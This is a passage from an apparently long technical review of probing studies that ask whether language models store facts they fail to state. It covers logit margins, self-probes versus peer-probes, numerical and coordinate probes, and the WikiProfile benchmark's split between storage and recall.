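To check that the method does not find hidden verdicts everywhere, Villuri and colleagues gave the same model a maze task. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the model could not tell that it was wrong from the position alone. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, almost no sign that the model knew the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the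 probe 0.704, which is the study's closest result to concealment, though the probe's signal is still modest.

The probe learns from labelled examples and can use whichever layer works best, while the margin is fixed, so a lead of a few hundredths may partly reflect the extra fitting. "Absence" means only that a linear probe found nothing. The three conditions also leave out one kind of failure. When arbitrary letters replaced YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one option order. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but assigned the letters the wrong way round, which no choice of threshold can correct.

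### Why a threshold cannot explain a gap in K

Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with P(True), and P(True) is a logit margin in another form. Because they computed it over the letters A and B alone,

$$
P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = z_A - z_B
$$

This function always rises with $m$, so ranking candidates by P(True) gives the same order as ranking them by the margin. K depends only on that order. Adding the same constant to every candidate's margin doesn't change the order, so a threshold offset cannot lower K. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues report is what remains after the comparison that Villuri and colleagues recommend.

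On the Volvo question, for example, P(True) converted back into margins is about 3.9 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", 2.8 for "BMW", 2.5 for "Volvo" and −1.1 for "BMW engines", with "Stellantis" far below. A threshold of zero accepts the first four, and four of the six judgments are correct. Raising it to 3 rejects "BMW" but also "Volvo", so the total is still four, and no other threshold does better. The probe separates all six correctly if the cut-off is between 0.065 and 0.080, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 would reject every candidate. The probe's accuracy therefore also depends on the threshold, and K does not account for this in either case.

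The objection can still apply to K in other ways. A model may lean towards YES more strongly for some answers than for others, for instance because "BMW Group" is a familiar name, and that bias does change the order of the answers. A researcher could estimate it by asking about the same answer with the product's name removed, then subtract the resulting margin. The letters A and B may also make P(True) a less accurate score, given how badly the 4B model handled arbitrary letters. Repeating the question with YES and NO would be an easy way to test this. The probe also had 2,000 labelled training questions, while P(True) had none. A small classifier that combined the output scores, trained on the same questions, would be a fairer comparison.

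Each of these changes would use only output probabilities, so any improvement would count as external knowledge and shrink the gap. How much it would shrink is unknown. The logic results give some reason to expect a large reduction, but they come from synthetic English problems that don't require recalling rare facts. The gap Gekhman and colleagues measured also differs greatly between Llama and Gemma models of similar size, so size alone does not ensure that entity facts reach the output.

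### Correct answers just below the top

Open questions have no pair of tokens to compare, but a researcher can check which tokens came close to being chosen. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* measures this with Hits@k, the share of questions for which the $k$ highest-scoring tokens include a match to the correct answer. In one example, a model asked for the capital of Washington state answers "Seattle" but also gives "Olympia" a high score.

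The correct answer was among Llama 3 8B's five most probable tokens much more often than it was the most probable one. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, the most probable token was correct 17.2 percent of the time (Hits@1). The top five included the correct answer (Hits@5) 48.3 percent of the time for the most popular entities and 36.9 percent for the least popular ones, according to the paper's tables, although its text gives 57.9 percent. The prompt allowed the model to answer "unsure", and in some of the cases where it did, the correct answer was the second most probable token.

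These figures overstate the model's knowledge. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "the" matches "Netherlands" and "New" matches both New York and New Zealand. The measure also allows five attempts and counts a correct answer even if it ranks below a wrong one.

A second experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of how much of this knowledge is usable. It removed "unsure", empty strings and other uninformative tokens from the candidates, appended the most probable remaining token to the prompt, and let the model continue. For the most popular DBpedia entities, accuracy rose from 9.8 to 13.6 percent for Llama 3 8B, from 11.2 to 23.0 percent for Llama 3 70B (the largest gain in the study), and from 16.5 to 16.7 percent for Mistral 7B. More than half of Llama 3 8B's original replies on this dataset were uninformative, so the procedure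 recovered a correct answer from only a small fraction of them. It also forces the model to guess when "unsure" was the right reply, which presumably introduces new errors.

Some correct answers are therefore visible in the output scores, and giving the model an option to say "unsure" suppresses some of them. This supports the view that a probe is often unnecessary, but it does not explain the cases in Gekhman and colleagues' study where the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model gave it almost no probability.

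### Whether another model's states would do as well

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might only be detecting how difficult the question is. For example, when Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new problems better than any probe that read the hidden states before the answer.

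Ashuach and colleagues tested this by comparing two probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. The self-probe is trained on that model's hidden states, and the peer-probe is trained on another model's. If the self-probe does better, the model has what they call privileged knowledge, information about its own correctness that an outside observer lacks. The probes nearly tied on the full test sets, but the model could still have privileged knowledge. The models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so a peer-probe can do well by detecting whether the other model would succeed.

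To remove this advantage, the researchers evaluated the probes only on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because one model's success there always means the other's failure, and a peer-probe could have learned to reverse its own model's signal. Self-probes outperformed peer-probes on these subsets for all three main models and all three factual datasets, but had no consistent advantage in mathematics at any depth of the network. Their advantage on factual questions was absent in early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and then grew, which is consistent with a signal that arises during recall.

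The advantage of about 5 percent is smaller than it sounds. It is the share of the distance to a perfect AUC that the self-probe closes:

$$
\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{peer}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{peer}}}
$$

In the analysis that adds a 32-billion-parameter model, the statistically significant differences in AUC between the self-probe and the peer-probe range from 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 closes 6.8 percent of the distance between the peer-probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1.0. This implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the peer-probe and 0.53 for the self-probe, which is barely better than guessing. At the best layer, the self-probe reaches about 0.56.

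Part of the difference may also arise because the peer-probe is handicapped. On every question in a disagreement subset, anything it has learned about its own model's chance of success points the wrong way. This would make Gemma's advantage look larger than it is. It would not rule out privileged knowledge, because the handicap exists only if the other model's states carry a private signal about that model's success.

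When the researchers reduced each question to its named entities and nouns, probes kept between 54 and 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets, so much of what they detect could be the model's familiarity with the entities mentioned.

All of this concerns probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. Such a probe can predict that a model will get Dante's birthplace right without identifying the birthplace as Florence. When a probe does decode values, equal results on two models may only mean that both have stored the fact, so comparing a model with a peer is informative when only one of them could have learned it.

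### Whether the probe learned the facts itself

The oldest of these doubts dates from research on BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. Researchers had estimated how many facts BERT stores by having it complete sentences about people and places, and they kept raising the estimate by tuning the wording of the prompts on training facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tuned vectors instead of words, which raised accuracy from 31.1 percent with handwritten prompts to 48.6 percent. They then asked whether BERT held that many more facts or whether tuning had encoded some of them in the prompts.

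The tuning facts and the test facts did not overlap, but some test answers could still be guessed from patterns in the tuning facts. A classifier that used no language model, and only counted which words in a subject's name go with which answers, got 24.6 percent of the test facts right. It got 62.0 percent for the relation between a product and its manufacturer, where a name like Chevrolet Impala contains the answer. The tuned prompts even got some correct answers from a copy of BERT with random parameters, which cannot have stored any facts.

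Zhong, Friedman and Chen therefore split the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if the word-counting classifier or a partly or wholly randomised BERT could predict it after training on the same data. Tuned prompts raised accuracy from 41.5 to 75.6 percent on the easy facts and from 24.3 to 33.0 percent on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts, though smaller, suggests that tuning also drew out facts BERT had stored, but a fact these classifiers could not predict may still be predictable from the training data in some other way.

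The same weakness affects the Volvo example. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the recorded answer, but "Volvo B58" contains only half of "Volvo Buses", so the question stayed in. A probe that had learned to prefer makers whose names overlap with the product's name would rank both Volvo answers above every BMW answer, even if the model knew nothing about the bus. Shared surnames give a similar clue for married couples. Overlapping names cannot explain the whole result, because the probe also beat the output scores for book authors and record labels, whose names seldom overlap with those of the books or musicians. And for relations this hard to guess, a probe can learn very little from other people's marriages about whom a particular person married.

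To control for this, besides separating training and test entities, researchers can run the probe on a randomised model or on shuffled labels, or compare it with one given only simple word vectors for the names. They can also remove the information that the answer depends on. When Villuri and colleagues took away the premises, a probe given only the conclusion reached an AUC of 0.817. Much of the original 0.96 therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. For conclusions altered to swap the roles of two things while keeping the same words, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. That difference is much better evidence that the model used the premises.

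Another control uses facts that the model cannot have learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. It compared questions written from that text with questions about events after March 2025, when the models already existed. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a linear probe scored 78 percent on the questions from the training text and about 51 percent on those about later events. A probe that relied on patterns in its training labels should not have dropped to chance.

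This evidence is weaker than it looks because the probe predicted whether OLMo 2's answer was correct, not what the answer was. The researchers had also removed every later question that any of the models answered correctly in 11 open-ended attempts, so the remaining questions were unusually hard. With five worked examples in the prompt, the same probe reached 70 percent on one of the two sets of later events, so the drop does not occur in every setting.

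Ye and colleagues also report that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts with 84 percent separability but expresses only 54 percent of them. The difference between these numbers does not measure hidden knowledge, because the 54 percent is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the 84 percent measures how well a probe predicts which answers are correct. If a model answers half the questions correctly and a probe always identifies which half, the probe scores 100 percent without revealing any hidden facts.

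### Checks for a claimed gap

A claim that hidden states contain more than the output shows is convincing to the extent that it survives checks like these:

1. Compare the probe with the best ranking that the output scores can give, such as the logit margin, and not just with the model's stated answer. If the probe learned from labelled examples, fit a simple correction to the output scores on the same examples.
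2. Rank answers to the same question, so that easy questions cannot raise the score.
3. Train a classifier on the visible text alone, and see whether the probe still works when the subject is missing or swapped for another.
4. Train the same kind of probe on another model. If only one model had the chance to learn the fact, use a copy from before that training.
5. Keep the tested facts, their reversed forms and closely related entities out of the probe's training set, and repeat the experiment on a model with random parameters.
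6. Include facts that postdate the model's training text. A probe that decodes those has learned them elsewhere.
7. Check the labels. In Villuri and colleagues' writing task, keyword matching marked 15.7 percent of one set of answers as correct and stricter judges only 5.5 percent, and the keyword labels created a probe signal by themselves.

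## Numerical facts about places, people and companies

A number can be nearly right, unlike the name of a manufacturer or a spouse. If a model puts a county's unemployment rate at 4.1 percent and the true rate is 4.3, the answer is useful even if the figure was not in the model's training data. Gaps between probes and answers are therefore harder to interpret for numbers, because a regression can estimate a county's figure well even if the model doesn't store it.

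The ridge regression that recovers latitude and longitude works for any quantity, and researchers usually grade its estimates with one of two measures. The first is $R^2$:

$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}
$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for entity $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the estimate, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. Perfect estimates score 1, giving every entity the average scores 0, and worse estimates score below 0. The other measure, Spearman's rank correlation, depends only on how the estimates and the true values are ordered. It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

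### County and company statistics

Buckmann and colleagues at the Bank of England compared a probe with a model's written answers on nine statistics for 3,142 US counties and nine for 1,986 US listed companies. They also used smaller datasets for Britain, Germany and the European Union. The main probe was a ridge regression on layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. Its input was the hidden state at the end of an unfinished sentence about the statistic, and the written answer was the number the model used to continue that sentence. The researchers split the counties by state but did not group the companies, so a probe could learn from some banks what a bank's accounts look like and apply this to other banks.

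| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| County mortgages at least 90 days late | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Company total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Company return on assets | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Company cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Company price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

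*Rank correlation with the true values, Llama 3 8B.*

Across the county and company statistics, the probe's rank correlation was on average 0.16 higher than that of the written answers for the 8B and 70B models. The gap was larger for the 1B and 3.8B models. A few statistics raise the average. At layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, the median difference is about 0.13, and two of the 18 statistics, businesses per 100,000 people and the cost-to-revenue ratio, account for more than two-fifths of the total difference.

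On common statistics, written answers did as well as the probe or better. Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For EU regions, its written life expectancies had a rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.73 for the probe. On less common county statistics, the written answers clustered on a few values, so hundreds of counties got the same number and could not be ranked against each other. The probe's estimates did not cluster, but they did not match the exact figures either.

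The clustering may come from the way a model writes a number. It must produce one string of digits, and when it is uncertain, the most likely string may be a typical or round figure that would suit many counties. A regression can return any value in between. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training against invented facts also contributes, by making models less likely to guess. However, they compared the probe with only one written number per county. Averaging many sampled answers, which would be the numerical version of comparing a probe with the logit margin, might reduce the clustering and narrow the gap.

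Reasoning before answering improved accuracy on only some statistics. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was compared with Qwen 2.5 32B, the general model it is built on, using 500 entities per statistic. When asked about late mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ-32B first gave a national rate of 3 to 4 percent, raised the possible effects of Hurricane Sandy, and later gave a national rate of 1.8 percent. It did much better than Qwen 2.5 on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 was worst, but showed no consistent gain elsewhere. It also used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. A probe on Qwen 2.5's hidden states was more accurate than either model's written answers on most statistics. QwQ-32B dates from early 2025 and is weak by current standards, so newer models may well close more of the gap by reasoning.

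### What the labelled examples contribute

The probe is trained on the true values for thousands of other counties, while the plain prompt contains none, and some of the probe's lead must come from this. Rank correlation removes the simplest advantage, because converting units or correcting a constant bias doesn't change how the counties rank. But the probe can also learn from the labels which features of a county correlate with late mortgages, which the model itself may never have learned.

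Using labels only to learn the direction of a correlation can remove much of a probe's apparent lead over the model's written answers. For burglary rates in EU regions, the written answers had a rank correlation of −0.43, so the model tended to give lower numbers to regions with more burglaries. Anyone with enough labels to notice this could reverse the order and get 0.43 from the text alone. The probe reached 0.62, so its lead would fall from 105 points to 19.

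With only 50 training examples, the probe already beat the written answers on nearly all the statistics. The researchers also tried putting five solved examples in the prompt, but on average this worked no better than the plain unfinished sentence. Five examples are far fewer than 50, but adding more could bias the model's answers. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, found that the numbers in such examples shift the model's answer towards them. The shift grew with the number of examples and was larger in smaller models.

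Buckmann and colleagues also found a way to estimate a statistic without training on its true values. They trained a small neural network on the model's hidden states, using true values as labels for all the other statistics and the model's own written answers as labels for the target statistic. The network's estimates were almost always better than those written answers, by 7.2 points on average. This is possible because a network can learn the part of the answers that varies with the hidden state more easily than it can learn their random errors. A network trained only on the other statistics usually did worse than the written answers.

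The 7.2 points are the study's best evidence that the hidden states add information to the written answers beyond what the labels for that statistic supply. They come from all five datasets, so subtracting them from the 16-point gap would not give the labels' share.

### Retrieving a figure or estimating one

The subtitle of Buckmann and colleagues' paper is "LLMs know more than they say". For late mortgage payments, this could mean that the model has stored each county's rate but does not state it. It could also mean that the hidden state contains general traits of the county, such as its income level and region, and that the probe has learned how these traits relate to late payments. In that case, the regression produces the rate, and the model has not stored it. The researchers lean towards this second reading when they refer to the model's generalised understanding of counties.

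For most statistics, the results are consistent with estimation. Written answers are most accurate for widely published figures, as would be expected if the model retrieves them, and the probe's advantage over written answers grows as those answers get worse. For companies, the probe did equally well on most statistics when the model's input was only the company's name, so its estimates did not depend on the model having started to answer the question. For regions, including the sentence that named the statistic did help. This could be because the model recalled a specific figure, or only because the sentence led it to represent the relevant traits more strongly.

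Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *What can LLM tell us about cities?* that a language model can often state traits of a place that help predict figures about it. One of their tasks was to predict taxi journeys in New York. They computed the totals from raw trip records, so a model is unlikely to have read them. A model asked for the hourly counts says it lacks the data or makes up numbers. But it can say that the Garment District is mainly commercial and Arden Heights mainly residential, which is enough to predict that taxis drop people off in the Garment District in the morning and pick them up in the evening.

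Across 41 tasks about cities and districts, Li and colleagues compared direct questions with two kinds of regression. One used Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer hidden states, compressed to 32 numbers. The other used written ratings, for which the model suggested relevant traits and scored each place on them from 0 to 10. The hidden states gave the lower error on 23 tasks and the written ratings on 18, which the researchers call a tie. With less compression, the hidden states might have had a clearer advantage. Still, the result suggests that someone who asks the model about relevant traits, and has labels to fit a regression, can get much of the information a probe uses to estimate a statistic from the model's text.

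Asking for the figure directly worked badly. Llama 3.1 8B's answers had a lower error than giving every place the average on only 2 of the 41 tasks, and GPT-4o's did on 12. The answers on the other tasks could still contain information, because the average is computed from true values and a few very large misses can greatly increase the measured error. In some cases, however, the answers clearly contained very little information. When Li and colleagues asked about mining output in 245 Chinese cities, 230 of the answers were "5" or "50".

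On a few tasks, direct answers were more accurate. For average home values in US cities, GPT-4o's direct answers had about one-eighth the error of a regression on its own ratings of the cities' traits. Its direct answers were also the most accurate for fine-particle pollution in European cities. General traits could hardly produce answers that precise, so GPT-4o had probably learned these figures or ones close to them.

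A linear probe is imprecise even when the model has the exact number, so the probe's imprecision is not further evidence that it estimates. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) fitted a line from last-layer representations of number tokens to the numbers and got an $R^2$ of 0.98, so a small error remains even when the model is about to write the number. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, report a much larger loss of precision. They collected the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, and kept only those for which the model gave the correct answer. Probes limited to one or two directions in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states still reached a rank correlation of only 0.63 for populations, compared with 0.84 for birth years.

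Part of the difficulty is the scale on which models represent numbers. In several models that AlQuabeh and colleagues tested, the distance between representations grew much more slowly than the numbers did. The representations of 100 and 1,000 were about as far apart as those of 1,000 and 10,000, or farther. A straight line fits such a scale badly. Buckmann and colleagues took logarithms of populations and other skewed statistics before fitting their probe, which should help.

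An exact written answer is better evidence of a stored figure than a probe's output. To find out whether probes also retrieve stored figures, researchers could test them on counties that are unusual for their type, such as a rich suburb where many mortgage payments are late because a large employer closed. A stored figure would be accurate in these cases, unlike an estimate from general traits. Buckmann and colleagues found that adding hidden states to a table of county statistics reduced the error in estimating its missing values by 14 percent on average. The hidden states therefore contain information that can't be inferred from the table's other columns, but that information could be about further general traits rather than stored figures.

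### Coordinates, dates and static word vectors

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes on the Llama 2 models predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for the 7B model and 0.91 for the 70B model. For the years historical figures died, $R^2$ ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. The probes did much worse on places within New York City, where $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.36. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly better, and adding a question about the location to the prompt made little difference.

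Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn more than surface statistics and have the basic ingredients of a world model. Their own checks supported this less clearly. When they held out a whole country from the probe's training data, the probe usually placed it in the right direction from other countries but in the wrong spot. They concluded that the probe had memorised how to convert the model's own coordinates into latitude and longitude, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of features for regions could explain the result without a map.

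Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for one word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so no network processes the name. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the same data. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death and 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 on coordinates for Llama 2.

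Word associations can do this because places in the same part of the world share vocabulary. For instance, the names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

Averaged word vectors cannot tell apart two towns with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles.

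| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (three sets) | 0.48–0.61 / 0.55–0.66 | 2,900–3,500 km | 0.54–0.65 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,450 km | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 760 km | 0.82 |

*Only places and people that have an article vector, which are easier for every method.*

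On year of death, the article vectors were statistically indistinguishable from Llama 2 7B. The comparison unfairly favors the article vectors, because each one is already tied to a specific entity, while Llama 2 must identify the place or person from the name alone. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. Still, their results show that fixed associations are enough to achieve most of the score.

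A high $R^2$ on world coordinates is also easier to reach than it looks. Barenholtz calculated that always answering with the average position of a place's country would score 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, higher than any of the Llama 2 probes. Within countries, the Llama 2 7B probe ordered places only weakly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though these were still higher than the 0.06 and 0.05 for averaged word vectors. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the places tested. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did better on held-out countries, probably because they were trained on neighbouring ones.

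Several of the 2023 findings remain true under this test. Probes can decode the coordinates and dates for names they have not seen, and Llama 2 is much more precise about places than any static vector. It also encodes some information about where places lie within a country. After Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. These fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed the information shared with static vectors. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since fitted smooth curves and surfaces to Llama 2 7B's representations of the US places and of the release dates of songs, films and books, where Gurnee and Tegmark had fitted straight lines.

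Static vectors also have no bearing on experiments that change the model's output. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracked release dates. When they fixed it at different values, the model predicted different decades for a famous song, film and book. The neuron can therefore affect the answer, at least for those three works. But accurate decoding alone no longer shows that the model contains a map or a timeline.

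Buckmann and colleagues did not compare their probes with static vectors. Earlier researchers had already predicted the population and GDP of countries and cities from such vectors, so static vectors may also produce part of the county results. Telling states apart cannot explain the county results, because in most states with at least 50 counties, the probe ordered the counties within the state better than the written answers did on every statistic the researchers could test except population.

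### Attributes that go together

A probe for one number can also succeed by reading a correlated number. People born later start work later, and large counties have more of almost everything. Takagi and colleagues measured how much such correlations affect probes for the years people were born, died and started work, and for five properties of places, including area and population, in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

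To separate two related attributes, they used partial correlation, which measures how well a probe's estimates $\hat{y}$ follow the true values $y$ once a third quantity $z$ is taken into account:

$$
r(\hat{y}, y \mid z) = \frac{r(\hat{y}, y) - r(\hat{y}, z)\, r(y, z)}{\sqrt{\left(1 - r(\hat{y}, z)^2\right)\left(1 - r(y, z)^2\right)}}
$$

Suppose a probe's estimates of the year someone started work have a correlation of 0.80 with the true year. In Takagi and colleagues' larger sample, the true starting year has a correlation of 0.98 with birth year. If the probe's estimates also have a correlation of 0.80 with birth year, their partial correlation with the true starting year, controlling for birth year, is only 0.13. Almost all of the probe's apparent success could then come from birth year.

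In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained to predict when people started work had a correlation of less than 0.2 with the start of work after controlling for birth year. When applied to questions about birth year, its correlation with birth year was above 0.4, even after controlling for the start of work. It predicted birth years better than the probe trained on them. Area and population showed a similar but weaker imbalance, with the area probe picking up population more than the population probe picked up area. Takagi and colleagues suggest that well-documented attributes dominate the representation and that the model reuses them to represent rarer ones.

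The birth-year result may have another explanation. The start-of-work probe was applied to hidden states from questions that asked for a birth year, so it may have found a general direction for "the year this question asks about". In that case, both facts may be stored, and the probe decodes the answer as the model prepares it. If the attributes instead share a direction because the model infers one from the other, the start of work may not be stored at all.

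The overlap also affects attempts to change what a model says. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a small number of directions that track properties such as birth year, and could manipulate them. As Takagi and colleagues note, those edits also changed other attributes of the same entity. An edit that changes Karl Popper's birth year may therefore change his year of death too, so a change in the output does not prove that the edited direction represents birth year alone.

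The company statistics most obviously share a link to company size. A direction that separates large firms from small ones would raise the probe's scores for both total assets (0.93) and market capitalisation (0.91), its two best results. Partial correlations would show how much each probe adds once the other is known. Ratios such as return on assets depend less directly on size, so size is a weaker explanation for the probe's score of 0.69 on that statistic, though industry could still account for much of it.

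## Stored facts the model fails to recall

Even when no training discourages a model from stating a fact it has stored, it can still answer wrongly because the question doesn't prompt it to recall that fact. A probe alone can't distinguish these recall failures from concealment.

Some apparent failures don't involve recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. In 77.3 percent of these cases, the new answer had a length or format that an exact-match grader rejects. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90 percent of the lost answers.

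### Testing storage and recall separately

In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues published WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

The storage tests use the Wikipedia passage about the band, which either breaks off at "along with bassist" or ends in a question about the bassist's name. To test recall, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions. Two of them, in different wordings, ask for the bassist (direct questions), and two ask which band Paterson formed with the others (reverse questions). The model answers each question eight times, and a language model grades the answers. The grade $g(q)$ is the share of correct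 answers among those that the grader can mark as right or wrong. If $E_f$ is the set of storage tests for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ is the set of recall questions, then

$$
f \text{ is encoded if } \exists\, q \in E_f:\ g(q) > 0.5, \qquad f \text{ is known if } \forall\, q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5
$$

Passing one storage test is enough to show that the model has stored a fact, but the fact counts as known only if the model usually gets all four recall questions right. The storage tests run with reasoning off, because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts. The recall questions run both with and without reasoning. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles.

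| Profile | How it would look for Love and Money | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | The model can't name Paterson even after reading the passage, and reasoning doesn't help with the questions | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recall failure | It completes the passage but misses at least one question, even with reasoning | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Recall with thinking | It completes the passage but needs to reason to get all four questions right | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
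| Direct recall | It completes the passage and answers all four questions without reasoning | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Inference without encoding | It can't complete the passage but works out the answers from other facts about the musicians | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

*Percentage of facts with each profile.*

GPT-5 had stored 95 percent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 percent, but without reasoning GPT-5 could not recall about a third of them and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

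Recall was especially poor for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most-visited. Many mistakes about obscure subjects that look like missing knowledge are therefore failures to recall stored facts.

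However, a recall failure in this sense can be slight. A model that always names the bassist when given the band, but names the band only half the time when given the bassist, doesn't count as knowing the fact. In the larger models, 40 to 50 percent of the errors came from facts the models got wrong only on the reverse questions. The storage tests check only whether a model can get from the band to the bassist, so they don't show that it can get from the bassist to the band. Calderon and colleagues rely for that on multiple-choice versions of the reverse questions, which the models answered at least as accurately as the direct ones.

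A correct completion also isn't perfect evidence that the model has stored the fact. The passages have a median length of 100 words, which gives the model plenty of context to guess from. The researchers used a language model to reject facts that were easy to guess from the passage, but some correct completions are probably still guesses.

### Comparing stored facts with decodable ones

WikiProfile measures storage by the model's behaviour, not with probes, so it counts a fact as encoded only if the model has produced it in response to at least one prompt. If a probe could decode a fact but neither storage test brought it out, WikiProfile would record an encoding failure. Conversely, a model might complete a passage correctly even though no linear probe could decode the fact from the subject's name. The 95 to 98 percent is therefore not comparable with K, and a probe might not find that share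 of the facts.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge reported in probing studies may consist of facts the model would state in the right context. On this view, Gemma 2 9B might well write "Volvo Buses" when continuing an encyclopedia article about the B58. Researchers could test this by running both methods on the same open model. If the suggestion is right, probes should succeed on most recall failures and fail on most encoding failures. A fact that a probe reliably decodes but that no passage gets the model to state would be hidden in a stronger sense, and would be a better candidate for concealment.

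### How much reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only about 5 to 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded. The second range is less certain because the strongest models had few unencoded facts; the published percentages imply only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Reasoning helped more where recall without it was weaker. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, the gain was 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. But rare facts also had more room for improvement, and reasoning recovered a smaller share of those Gemini 3 Pro had missed, about 55 percent compared with 73 percent for popular facts. Even with reasoning, the model is therefore still more likely to miss a rare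 stored fact than a popular one.

When the models trained to reason did so, they gave the correct answer more consistently across the eight attempts. This doesn't fit the explanation that reasoning only makes the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. That explanation does fit most of the Gemma 3 models, which weren't trained to reason and which the researchers prompted to think step by step. These models became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get most of them right. Gemma 3 27B recovered only about a fifth of the stored facts it had missed.

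Reasoning could also let a model infer the answer from related facts. For example, it might have stored that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and infer that their first gig was there. Calderon and colleagues think retrieval explains more of the gain, because the questions need only one fact and the gain depends strongly on whether the model has stored it. They acknowledge that inference could produce some of this dependence, since a model that lacks a fact is also likely to lack the related facts needed to infer it.

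Ruscio and Thompson compared reasoning with another way to prompt recall, supplying the first token of the correct answer. On questions that two models had failed, this cue recovered about 60 percent of the answers that reasoning recovered in at least one of 16 attempts, but only 27 to 34 percent of the others. The two methods tend to recover the same facts, which supports the view that those facts are stored. However, the overlap is far from complete, and the first part of a name can also help a model guess the rest.

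### Extra computation and related facts

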